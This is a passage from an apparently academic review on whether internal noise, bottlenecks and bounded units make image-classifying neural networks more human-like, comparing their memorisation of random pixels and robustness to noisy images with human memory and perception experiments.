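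Measuring the size of the activations before and after training would show whether they grew relative to the noise when the networks were trained on photographs but not when they were trained on random pixels. Training without normalisation would show how much normalisation contributed.

### Whether the noise was on when accuracy was measured

The experimenters used a ready-made noise layer. According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.layers.GaussianNoise* documentation, this layer adds noise only during training, so such a program normally measures test accuracy with the noise switched off.

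Experimenters can measure training accuracy with the noise on or off. The program usually reports a running figure for each epoch, computed on the training batches with the noise on. An experimenter can also run the finished network over the training set again with the noise off. Tsvetkov and colleagues don't say which they did.

The two figures could differ greatly. Suppose a network has memorised a random label for every image, but its activations for different images lie close together. Noise would often shift one image's activations into the range of another's, so the network would score badly even though its weights stored the labels. With the noise off, it might score perfectly. A low score with the noise on would therefore show only that the network couldn't reliably use what it had stored, not that it had stored nothing.

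Measuring accuracy with the noise on matters less for the main result than for the results at lower noise levels. Gradient descent minimises the error with the noise on, so training doesn't favour storing labels in a form that only a noise-free network could use. A network that is still at chance after 100 noisy epochs has probably stored very little. At lower noise levels, where accuracy on random pixels lies between chance and perfect, the measured accuracy may well understate what the network has memorised. Reporting accuracy both with and without noise would show whether it does.

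Turning the noise off after training also weakens the comparison with the brain, because neurons remain noisy after learning. A network with noise only during training is more like one trained with an unusual regulariser than like a noisy visual system.

### Whether sigmoid units limit information or slow learning

The noise-free sigmoid networks behaved as theory predicts, since bounded units can still use fine differences between values. Tsvetkov and colleagues find the severity of their bottleneck hard to calculate for a related reason. A 32-bit activation might differ between two images by only 0.00001, and they can't tell whether such a difference affects what the network does. They suggest rounding the activations, or using units with only two possible outputs, to make the bits countable.

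With noise, the bound should prevent the activations from growing. Sigmoid units could also lower accuracy on random pixels because they tend to learn slowly. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one such slope at each hidden layer. Over four hidden layers, the slopes alone can shrink the gradient to 1/256 of its size or less, unless large weights or normalisation compensate. Noise slows learning further.

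Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because the sigmoid networks without noise learned the random pixels in the same 100 epochs. But it could account for part of the decline as noise increased, and the learning rate schedule makes this more likely. The rate decayed by 0.05 every epoch. If that means a 5% reduction each time, it ended at 0.6% of its initial value, and the last 50 epochs contributed only about 7% of the learning rate summed over training. A network about to begin memorising at epoch 60 would then have had almost no chance to do so.

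The same reservation applies to the ReLU networks, because memorisation can start very late, as Anagnostidis and colleagues found. The 2020 results show that noise greatly lowers effective capacity for this training procedure, but they don't rule out a noisy network eventually learning the random pixels.

Testing a bounded function without shallow slopes would separate the two effects. A ReLU unit clipped at 1 has a slope of 1 between its limits, so it restricts the activations without weakening the corrections that pass through it. If clipped units and sigmoid units failed at the same signal-to-noise ratio, limited information would be the better explanation.

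### The conflict with Arpit and colleagues

Tsvetkov and colleagues interpret the earlier results as showing that Gaussian noise on hidden units doesn't reduce memorisation. Arpit and colleagues state this less strongly, but their results for noise still differ from the 2020 results in two ways. They saw little benefit on random data and, according to Tsvetkov and colleagues, a fall in test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which didn't happen in 2020.

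Tsvetkov and colleagues regard the strength of the noise as the critical difference. The strongest effect in 2020 appeared at about twice the earlier maximum of 0.3. This explanation is convincing for random data. The AlexNet-style network of Arpit and colleagues used batch normalisation before every ReLU, so the estimates in the table should apply to it fairly well. By those estimates, the signal was still almost four times as strong as the noise at σ = 0.3.

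Stronger noise can't explain the difference on photographs, because accuracy fell more in the experiments with weaker noise. The cause may be the network or the training schedule. Arpit and colleagues used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, and halved the learning rate every 15 epochs. They also plotted the best validation accuracy for each setting, which should make a loss look smaller.

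The other difference that Tsvetkov and colleagues mention is that the earlier experiments used random labels, while theirs used random pixels. It is hard to say which kind of memorisation internal noise should hinder more. Noise should make it especially difficult to give two similar photographs different labels, which would make random labels harder to memorise. But photographs, unlike images made of random pixels, differ in ways that survive averaging, such as overall brightness and colour, and a network might use these to tell most of them apart despite the noise.

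The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because both groups found that memorisation continued with noise up to 0.3, and only one group tested higher levels. The most useful missing measurement would be training on random labels at σ = 0.6, ideally with both groups' networks and schedules. Tsvetkov and colleagues call for work to test whether the results would hold in a direct replication, and add only that preliminary findings supported their own data.

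### The 2023 paper and larger networks

In the journal version, published in 2023, Tsvetkov and colleagues again found that only internal noise could reduce accuracy on random data to chance by itself. This doesn't rule out a partial effect from the bottleneck or the bounded activation function alone, though the 2020 version found none. The main addition is a test on people, whose learning of random patterns was extremely limited even when there were few to learn.

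The 2023 paper attributes the gap between people and networks to the networks' excess capacity. Research on working memory, the short-term store people use while reasoning or comparing things, offers a different kind of explanation. *Human-like capacity limits in working memory models result from naturalistic sensory constraints* describes networks that take in raw images and have to remember them. Pretraining the sensory part on natural images was enough to give the networks human-like limits, without restricting the memory itself.

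People have spent years looking at ordinary scenes before they see a random pattern, whereas the networks of Tsvetkov and colleagues started with random weights and were trained only on random pixels. Experience could therefore explain some of the difference that they attribute to capacity. One could check this by training a network on photographs, freezing its early layers, and then training the rest on random pixels without internal noise. If this network also failed to memorise the patterns, internal noise would not be necessary to reproduce the human limit.

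It is also uncertain how the constraints scale. CIFAR-10 has small images and only ten classes, so a network may be able to give up much capacity that it would need for a harder task. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?*, tested the bottleneck on a much larger problem by adding one to a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and training it on ImageNet. Even tight bottlenecks barely affected accuracy. Some of the retina-like filters appeared as they had in simpler networks, but the responses to colour differed notably.

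Harris and colleagues also found that the bottleneck made the network rely slightly but consistently more on shape. Their results support the claim that a large network doesn't need a wide early layer on real photographs. They don't address internal noise, which had the largest effect in the smaller networks. Noise could reduce accuracy more on ImageNet, where a thousand classes leave less room for error than ten.

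## Behavioural experiments: how much people learn from random patterns

The case for constraining networks relies on the claim that people can't learn to sort random images into arbitrary classes. In 2020 Tsvetkov and colleagues assumed this, describing 50,000 noise images as more than human observers could learn. By 2023 they had tested people, and they report that learning on such tasks was "extremely limited, even with few stimuli". Yet people can remember thousands of pictures and can learn some random patterns, so a small memory is unlikely to fully explain the poor learning.

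The networks' task is too long to give to a person. At five seconds per image, one pass through 50,000 images would take about 69 hours, and the networks' 100 epochs would take nearly 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. A person's failure to learn the full set would therefore be weak evidence about their memory. Failure with few images is more informative, because people have time to see each one repeatedly.

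Even with few images, a person can fail to see how one image of random pixels differs from another, to remember the difference until the image appears again, or to remember the image's class.

### Memory for thousands of pictures

In a 1973 experiment by Standing, people saw 10,000 pictures and then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They were right 83% of the time, according to *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*. Guessing gives 50% on such a test, so someone who remembered about 6,600 of the pictures and guessed on the rest would score 83%. In another experiment, people saw 2,560 slides for ten seconds each and scored above 90% several days later.

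This test demands much less than classification does. Choosing between two pictures with 83% accuracy conveys about 0.34 bits per picture, or 3,400 bits for all 10,000. Sorting the same pictures perfectly into ten random classes would take about 33,000 bits. (These figures count only what the answers reveal, and people may store more.)

The test was also easier because the old and new pictures were rather dissimilar. People may have needed to remember only a short description of each picture, such as "a dog on a beach". Short descriptions would not help them tell images of random pixels apart, because all such images have the same description.

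Later experiments used pictures that were more alike. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes one with thousands of objects, in which people picked the right object even when the alternative showed the same object in a different state. In another, people recognised 400 pictures of doors with about 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell by 20% when the experimenters removed the details around the doors. People evidently remember more about a picture than a phrase describing it, but distinctive details help them. An image of random pixels has plenty of detail, but none of it is familiar.

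*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that children already have this kind of memory, so it may not require lifelong practice with objects. However, even young children have spent years looking at objects.

People could probably learn random labels for a fair number of photographs, much as they learn the names of new acquaintances. If so, the human limit applies far more to random pixels than to random labels. A network with a human-like constraint should show the same difference, so testing people and networks on both tasks would be better than testing them on random pixels alone.

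### Memory for noise in sound, touch and vision

People can also remember noise itself. The standard demonstration comes from Agus, Thorpe and Pressnitzer, who in 2010 had people listen to bursts of hiss and judge whether part of the sound repeated. *Formation and suppression of acoustic memories during human sleep* explains the three kinds of burst that the method uses:

- In plain noise, nothing repeats.
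- In repeated noise, a segment recurs within the burst but never returns in later bursts.
- In reference noise, the recurring segment is the same one in many bursts across the experiment.

Listeners did better on reference noise than on repeated noise. The two have the same structure, so listeners must have remembered the reference segment from earlier bursts, and the memory lasted at least two weeks. In *Long Term Memory for Noise*, Viswanathan, Rémy and colleagues (2016) used a similar task with one-second noises whose two halves were identical. They tested listeners again four weeks later and concluded that the memory was robust.

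Listeners seem to remember small parts of the sound. According to *Long-term implicit memory for sequential auditory patterns in humans*, the memory persists when the noise is played backwards, and even when it is cut into pieces of 10 to 20 milliseconds and shuffled. Some samples of noise are also much more memorable than others.

A similar result holds for touch. In *Learning and recognition of tactile temporal sequences by mice and humans*, 11 people learned to recognise one random sequence of vibrations on a fingertip and to reject scrambled versions of it. They did at least as well when retested a week or more later.

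These tasks are much easier than sorting random images, because neither required people to learn an arbitrary class for each of many patterns. Listeners judge whether a sound repeats, and can succeed by remembering one striking moment in it. The touch experiment had a single target.

Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, came closer to the networks' task. They made ten textures by filtering Gaussian noise, and asked people to identify them. Each trial went as follows:

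1. One of the ten textures appeared for 200 milliseconds, with varying contrast and under varying amounts of added noise.
2. After a blank screen of another 200 milliseconds, small, clear pictures of all ten textures appeared.
3. The person clicked on the one they had just seen, and a tone told them whether they were right.

In the first experiment, 96 students practised for 21, 63, 105 or 840 trials. They returned the next day for 840 more, half with the same textures and half with new ones. At the start of practice, the groups identified 15% to 21% of the textures correctly, where chance is 10%. Everyone improved by the second day, even those with new textures, so part of what they had learned was how to do the task. But after 105 or more practice trials, people with the same textures did significantly better than people with new ones, so about ten views of each random pattern were enough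 for people to learn something specific to it.

The difference after 105 trials was only just significant (p = 0.046), with 12 people in each half of the group. The overall result is more reliable because the advantage of familiar textures grew steadily with practice. A second experiment with a week between sessions gave similar results.

Two features of the design made the textures easier to learn than images of random pixels. People chose from pictures that remained on the screen, so they didn't have to remember an arbitrary class. The filter also removed all fine detail, leaving only light and dark blobs about an eighth to a quarter of the image wide. About 40 numbers can describe such a texture, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10-sized image of random pixels. So people can learn visual noise, at least when the patterns are few and coarse and the task doesn't require labels.

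### Rules that people fail to learn

People sometimes fail to learn even when the images do contain a pattern. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and networks to sort artificial figures into five classes. Each figure consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five bars. Every figure in a class had the same arrangement of bars, which the researchers call the shape.

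A second feature also identified the class. Depending on the experiment, it was the position and colour of a single patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Other details varied at random from figure to figure.

Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training figures for one second each and learned after every answer whether it was right. Between blocks of training they classified new figures without feedback. These test figures came in four kinds, so that the pattern of scores would reveal which feature a learner was using:

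| Test figure | Score of a learner who uses shape | Score of a learner who uses the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, as in training | High | High |
| Shape from one class, other feature from another (shape counts as correct) | High | Low |
| Shape only | High | Low |
| Other feature only | Low | High |

When the shape and another feature both predicted the class perfectly, people scored 70% to 89% on figures with both. In the experiments on patch position, bar colour and patch size, they scored 20% to 24% on figures without the shape, where chance is 20%. They had learned the shape and ignored the other feature.

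Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from 20% of the training figures, which made the other feature more reliable than shape. People still scored only 18% to 24% on that feature. By contrast, a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet favoured it from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively once it predicted the class better than shape did. VGG-16 and AlexNet showed the same pattern.

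The colour of the whole figure was the exception. Hardly anyone learned both colour and shape. When the two were equally reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, only seven relied on shape.

A further experiment removed the shape altogether, so that people could not fall back on it. Four groups of ten people each saw 500 training figures with one predictive feature:

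| Feature that predicted the class | People's accuracy on new figures (chance 20%) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.67% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.40% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.47% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.47% |

The network learned all four features well. The groups were small, but the gap between 98.67% and chance is too large to be explained by group size.

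Malhotra and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. In a pilot study, they highlighted a patch in one figure and asked people to click on the same position in the next. The typical error was a quarter of a patch's width, so people could see and briefly remember even the smallest feature. In another experiment, they told people which kind of feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and raised the pay. People still performed at chance on the single patch and the single bar.

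The proposed explanation is that people lack the working memory to link these features to classes. To discover which bar colour identifies a class, a person may have to remember five colours, compare them with the colours in earlier figures of that class, and eliminate those that don't recur. Learning a class by its shape doesn't require these comparisons. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not measure working memory or vary the number of bars.

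Malhotra and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner with no preference for any feature would learn both features from the training trials, so a lack of information in the training figures can't explain the failure. People might still need more practice than an ideal learner, and Malhotra and colleagues accept that some participants might eventually switch to the more predictive feature, for instance when it is patch size.

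This failure differs from the failure on random data because the rule takes very little storage. Five colours, one for each class, are enough to classify every figure in the bar experiment. A network with too little capacity to memorise random pixels could therefore still learn the rule, and would then differ from people as much as an ordinary network does. Internal noise might hide a single patch but would probably have less effect on a whole bar. Training constrained networks on these figures would show whether the constraints make them fail to learn the rule, as people do.

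The experiments also bear on whether experience explains human limits. Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had learned to prefer shape by training on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. They froze 49 of its 50 layers, then trained it on the new figures. Freezing limited its training accuracy to just over 70%, compared with above 99% otherwise, but the network still favoured the other feature over shape when that feature was more predictive. If a strong preference for shape doesn't stop a network from using local details, experience with photographs alone may not be enough to make networks fail as people do.

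### Whether the comparison is fair

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do in a particular test. When people fail on random images, they show poor performance, and the cause of the failure determines whether a lower-capacity network is a good model of it.

If people can't see how two images of random pixels differ, their failure to learn them is little evidence about memory. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person sees fine static that looks much the same everywhere. Asking people whether two images are identical, first showing them side by side and then one after the other, would help distinguish failures of perception from failures of memory.

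Researchers can also reduce the visual information that networks receive. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* describes an experiment that built images from many small wave-like elements and gave networks fewer of them until the networks' accuracy at identifying letters fell to the human level. With a similar adjustment for random pixels, researchers could compare memory between people and networks that see equally well. If an unconstrained network then failed on random pixels too, the limit would lie in the eye or early visual system, and researchers would not need to reduce the network's capacity to store what it sees.

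Too little practice could also explain near-chance accuracy. In the texture experiments of Bennett and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials, so each doubling of practice raised it by about the same amount. A person who is near chance after an hour might still be learning slowly. Likewise, constrained networks that are at chance after 100 epochs might learn later.

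People may also process random patterns differently from natural images. Bates, Gershman and Alvarez (2023) compared networks with people on visual working memory. Features from deep networks helped predict which trials with natural images people found difficult, but accounted less well for the results with artificial images. The researchers suggest that people may use distinct cognitive systems or brain areas for the two kinds of image. If so, a network designed to recognise photographs could have the right capacity and still be a poor model of how people handle random pixels.

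### What a closer match would require

A network at chance on 50,000 random images matches people in one failure only, and a very uninformative one. If a learner has memorised m of n images and guesses on the rest, its accuracy with c classes is

accuracy = m/n + (1 − m/n)/c

With ten classes, a learner that has memorised 500 of the 50,000 images scores 10.9%, while one that has memorised none scores 10%. On a graph, both scores would look like chance. On a set of 1,000 images, the learner that can memorise 500 would score 55%, and the other would still score 10%.

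People and networks are therefore best compared on small sets of images. The noisy networks rose above chance as the number of images fell, but a human-like network would have to do so at the same set sizes as people. The comparison should also vary the number of images and the number of classes independently. If people can remember ten random images but confuse their labels, they should do better with two classes than with ten, even after a correction for guessing.

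Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make a more general case for such tests in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that a model should explain experiments that deliberately vary one factor, and that networks with little in common with biological vision can still predict human errors or brain activity well. Tsvetkov is a co-author, so the group itself sets this standard for models of vision. Internal noise meets the standard for random data only if it reproduces the effects of changing the set size and the amount of practice.

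Learning curves would provide another test. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Contrasting learning dynamics*, found that people apply what they learn to new images immediately, whereas networks' ability to do so lags behind their learning of the training images. The curves may also differ on random data, where there is nothing to generalise. People's accuracy on the textures rose gradually from the start, but when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the error hardly fell at first and then dropped fast. This contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and an average over many people can look smooth even if each person improves suddenly.

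Learners with the same overall score may also make different mistakes. In the hearing experiments, only some samples of noise were memorable. Arpit and colleagues found no such differences between random-pixel images in their network. If people consistently find certain random images easier, for example because a cluster of pixels happens to look like a face, a human-like network should find the same ones easier. Adding Gaussian noise to every unit does not make this likely unless the network has also learned from photographs what a face looks like.

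Classes of random patterns with a shared structure would test whether a network fails on unrelated patterns because they have nothing in common. Posner and Keele (1968) created such classes by distorting a few original dot patterns, or prototypes. People learned the classes and recognised the prototypes well without having seen them. Maldegem and Tuytelaars (2025) trained three convolutional networks on such patterns, and none matched the human results, though two did better on unseen prototypes than on other new patterns. A constrained network should be able to learn these classes while failing on unrelated dot patterns, and should show a stronger advantage for the prototypes than ordinary networks do.

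Lower capacity doesn't make networks more human-like in every task. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes networks that chose repeatedly among options whose rewards changed over time. Higher-capacity networks explored more systematically and less randomly, which the paper's authors regard as closer to human behaviour, though these networks still differed from people in how often they repeated earlier choices. The task doesn't involve images or random labels, so the finding doesn't contradict the results on random pixels, but it does mean that a constraint chosen to reproduce one human failure could make a network less like people on other tasks.

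## Tests on degraded images: the constrained networks gain little

People can recognise a dog through static, fog or blur. One hope was that constrained networks would share some of this ability. Tsvetkov and colleagues tested this in 2020 with two kinds of image noise. Internal noise did not help ReLU networks and helped sigmoid networks only slightly.

### People and networks in 2018

The two kinds of image noise came from a 2018 benchmark. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The task was to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

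Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit feedback between brain areas, because the networks have no feedback. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in total.

Each experiment tested one kind of degradation. The experimenters removed or inverted the photograph's colours, lowered its contrast, blurred it, filtered out everything except fine detail, rotated it, scrambled its structure in five ways, or added uniform noise. For uniform noise, they converted the photograph to greyscale, cut its contrast to 30%, and added a random value between −w and w to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

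The networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, slightly at low contrast and with two of the scrambling methods, and by more on the rest. The networks also became biased towards certain answers. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the classes.

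Geirhos and colleagues give exact figures for another network, a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch on clean colour photographs of the 16 classes:

| Test images | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs, unaltered | 88.5% | 96.7% |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% |
| Strong blur, or fine detail only | about 49% | about 20% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 78.5% | 36.5% |
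| Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | 45.6% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of pixels | not tested | 6.1% |

This network was trained on only about a fifth of the ImageNet photographs. That may be why it did so much worse than people at low contrast, where the three networks trained on all of ImageNet nearly matched them. It performed at chance on both kinds of noise.

### Training on one kind of noise

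Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on degraded photographs. The results for noise were:

| Training images | Test on uniform noise | Test on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean colour photographs | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Eight kinds of image, without uniform noise | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Eight kinds of image, without salt-and-pepper noise | 71.5% | 13.6% |

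A network trained on images with uniform noise recognised such images far better than people did, but it performed at chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which looks much the same to a person. Training on several degradations at once helped little with a kind of noise the network had not seen.

The two kinds of noise are about equally strong at these settings, so strength can't explain this failure. Uniform noise changes pixel values by about 0.20 (root mean square over all pixels), and salt-and-pepper noise by about 0.22. The trained networks had evidently learned to deal with a particular kind of noise rather than becoming insensitive to changes of that size in general.

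The results also cast doubt on excess capacity as the main obstacle. These networks had no internal noise and no bottleneck, yet reached about 80% after training on the right images.

Later work on training with noisy images, such as *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), reported wider benefits than Geirhos and colleagues had found.

### How the gap has narrowed since 2018

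The large gap between people and networks applies to the networks of 2018. Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with newer networks, using 90 participants and 85,120 trials. The best networks did better than people on most test sets, at least when people saw each image only briefly.

According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), which reviews that comparison, the design of the 52 networks made little systematic difference. Those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it overall. But even for the best networks, agreement with people about which images were hard was only about half the agreement between one person and another.

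More training data may have closed the gap partly because it included the degradations themselves. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that large collections of web images already contain noisy and blurred pictures, so a test on noise or blur no longer shows how well a network handles unfamiliar distortions. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are small pictures. They tested 19 people and a wide range of networks on them, and the best networks matched or outperformed the best people.

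Tsvetkov and colleagues' networks trained only on the clean photographs of CIFAR-10, so the noise in their test images really was new to them.

### Experiment 3: constrained networks on noisy photographs

For their third experiment, Tsvetkov and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, with and without internal noise, with and without a bottleneck, and with either ReLU or sigmoid units. They then tested them on CIFAR-10 test images with added uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. They picked these two because networks had lost the most accuracy on them in the 2018 benchmark and had differed most from people. (For salt-and-pepper noise, the benchmark had no human data, only an informal judgement that people would do about as well as on uniform noise.)

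The image noise level ranged from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. For salt-and-pepper noise, this number is the probability that a pixel turns black or white. For uniform noise, Tsvetkov and colleagues call it the variance, but it is probably w, because a variance of 0.5 would require random values of up to ±1.22, more than the whole range from black to white.

The effect of internal noise depended on the rest of the network:

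| Network | Uniform noise in the image | Salt-and-pepper noise in the image |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with or without bottleneck | No gain | No gain |
| Sigmoid, no bottleneck | No gain reported | Slight gain at low levels |
| Sigmoid with bottleneck | Gain | Gain |

All the ReLU networks had similar accuracy, and the one without internal noise did best. Among sigmoid networks without a bottleneck, those with moderate internal noise did better on images with a little salt-and-pepper noise, but lost this advantage as the image noise increased. In sigmoid networks with a bottleneck, the advantage was larger and extended to uniform noise.

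Tsvetkov and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers in the text, where they call the gains "slight" and "modest". The drop in accuracy for the ReLU networks was also small. With only four runs per setting, chance could account for part of such small differences. They state in the abstract that no method consistently improved performance on altered images.

The gains are also relative to sigmoid networks without internal noise. That comparison shows what internal noise adds to a sigmoid network, but not whether the fully constrained network recognises noisy images better than an ordinary ReLU network. The comparison with a ReLU network matters more to someone deciding whether to constrain a network.

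The results are too mixed to show that reduced memorisation caused the gain. If it did, the networks that memorised least should have gained most. But in sigmoid networks without a bottleneck, the gain appeared with moderate internal noise, even though high internal noise suppresses the learning of random pixels more. The larger gain with a bottleneck fits the explanation better, because the bottleneck further reduced memorisation in noisy networks.

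The experiment tested only two degradations, both of which change scattered pixels at random. It left out blur, low contrast, rotation and the benchmark's other distortions, on which a constrained network might do better or worse. In the 2023 journal version, Tsvetkov and colleagues again tested constrained networks on images unlike those in training and observed "little benefit".

### Why internal noise is poor practice for image noise

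Internal noise might fail to help because it affects the activations differently from image noise. Each unit receives its own independent draw of internal noise, but image noise reaches the units through the filters, so one noisy pixel changes many activations together. Suppose two filters with weights a and b look at the same patch, and each pixel value has independent noise of variance η². The shifts in the two units' total inputs then have the covariance

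cov = η² (a · b)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching weights. The shifts are uncorrelated only if this sum is zero. Neighbouring units that use the same filter also share pixels. A 3 × 3 filter moved by one pixel still covers six of the same nine positions, so if all its weights are equal, the two units' shifts have a correlation of 6/9, or about 0.67.

Correlated noise is harder to remove by averaging. If n units each have noise of standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation ρ, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of

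σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The standard deviation of the average over 100 units is 0.1σ if their noise is independent, but 0.71σ if the noise has a correlation of 0.5. A network that has learned to cope with internal noise by averaging over many channels may therefore have little protection against noise in the image. Blur and low contrast are even less like internal noise, because they shift the activations systematically, which averaging cannot remove.

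Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this difference directly. They trained a small convolutional network with tanh units on Fashion MNIST, then proceeded as follows:

1. They passed clean and degraded versions of the training images through the network and recorded how the degradation changed the activations in the second convolutional layer.
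2. They calculated how these changes varied and which units changed together.
3. They added Gaussian noise with the same correlations to that layer, froze the weights up to that point, and retrained the later layers on clean images.
4. For comparison, they did the same with independent noise of the same average variance, and without noise.

On images with strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with correlated noise, 29% with independent noise and 30% without noise. Independent noise gave limited protection against Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and snow in the image, and little or none against the other degradations. This agrees fairly well with Experiment 3, where the networks that gained also had bounded units and the test images contained random pixel noise. Preble and colleagues report similar results for a vision transformer and for CIFAR-10.

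But to produce correlated noise, the experimenters needed examples of the degradation on which they later tested the network, so the method is close to training on degraded images. When they fitted the noise to one degradation and tested on another, it mostly gave little or no benefit, and stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar restriction to familiar degradations in 2018 for networks trained on noisy photographs.

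An earlier experiment used correlations that did not depend on the test images. Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, added noise to the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Two units' noise was more strongly correlated if they were close together or had similar filters, as in the visual cortex. The test images had parts covered in six different ways, for example by bars or a checkerboard. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same network without noise:

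| Noise in the first layer | Clean images | Covered images |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no dropout | −2.9 | −1.8 to +1.9 |
| Correlated, no dropout | +5.3 | +1.3 to +15.8 |
| Independent, with dropout | +0.9 | +0.3 to +4.2 |
| Correlated, with dropout | 0.0 | −4.7 to +7.2 |

Without dropout, correlated noise helped with every kind of covering, though part of this gain came from the network being better on all images. With dropout, correlated noise had an inconsistent effect, while independent noise gave small gains throughout. These figures are for Gaussian noise. Dutta and colleagues also tested Poisson noise, and report that, across both types, some form of correlated noise gave the best result in 10 of 12 cases. They tested only covered images, not noisy or blurred ones. To save computing time, they gave the network's first layer ten channels instead of the usual 96, so it had a mild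 bottleneck in every condition.

There is thus direct evidence, from small networks, that the correlations matter. Nobody has measured whether they explain the results of Tsvetkov and colleagues.

Averaging could also explain why the bottleneck increased the gain in Experiment 3, though this is conjecture. Averaging over many channels doesn't remove image noise, because all the channels at one position receive the same noisy pixels. A network with only two channels has to average over neighbouring positions instead, which reduces noise that differs from pixel to pixel. If this explanation is right, a bottleneck with internal noise should help against pixel noise but not against blur or low contrast.

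### Texture as a shared but fragile feature

A network that can't memorise can still depend on features that noise easily destroys. Most pictures of cats show the fine texture of fur, so a network can learn to recognise cats by it without memorising any single picture. Random changes to the pixels can hide this texture while leaving the outline of the cat clear. Limiting memorisation wouldn't obviously make the network rely on the outline instead.

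Tsvetkov and colleagues mention earlier work that found such a reliance on texture, and suggest testing constrained networks on blurred images. Blur removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes, so a network that had shifted towards shape should lose less accuracy. They did not run this test in 2020, so we don't know whether their constrained networks still relied on texture. In experiments on ImageNet, Harris and colleagues found that a bottleneck increased reliance on shape only slightly.

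Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people's preference for shape may help them recognise degraded images, though their own experiments used clean artificial figures.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) provides stronger but still indirect support. Its training method, modelled on how human sight develops, produced networks that relied more on shape. As blur increased, their accuracy fell about as gradually as people's did. The paper also tested 16 other degradations. At high severity, these networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images of poor technical quality. Robustness and reliance on shape increased together, but the training method could have caused each separately. An experiment that changed only the reliance on shape would be better evidence.

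### The length of image noise

A smoother network tolerates small changes to an image, and degradation may simply be too large a change for this to help. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. Uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of

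0.20 × √3,072 ≈ 11

The guaranteed radius in the earlier example of randomised smoothing was about 0.32. The uniform noise is about 35 times as long, so a guarantee of that size does not cover it.

This comparison makes the shortfall look worse than it is. The guarantee holds even in the most harmful direction. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions and moves the image only about 0.20 in any one of them. If the nearest class boundary were flat and 0.32 away, the noise would carry the image across it only about 6% of the time. A network can therefore do well under noise much longer than its guaranteed radius. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 (typical length about 8.3). It classified 77.5% of test images correctly under that noise, compared with 95% for an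 ordinary network on clean images.

The calculation therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict failure. Whether the noise causes errors depends on how many boundaries surround an image and how close they are, which Tsvetkov and colleagues did not measure in their constrained networks. The 2018 benchmark also cuts the contrast to 30% before adding noise. This reduces the distance between any two photographs to 30% of what it was, so the same noise is larger relative to that distance. Tsvetkov and colleagues adapted their code from that benchmark but don't say whether they kept the reduction in contrast. If they did, their noisy images were degraded in two ways at once.

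## Comparison studies: which changes do improve recognition of degraded images

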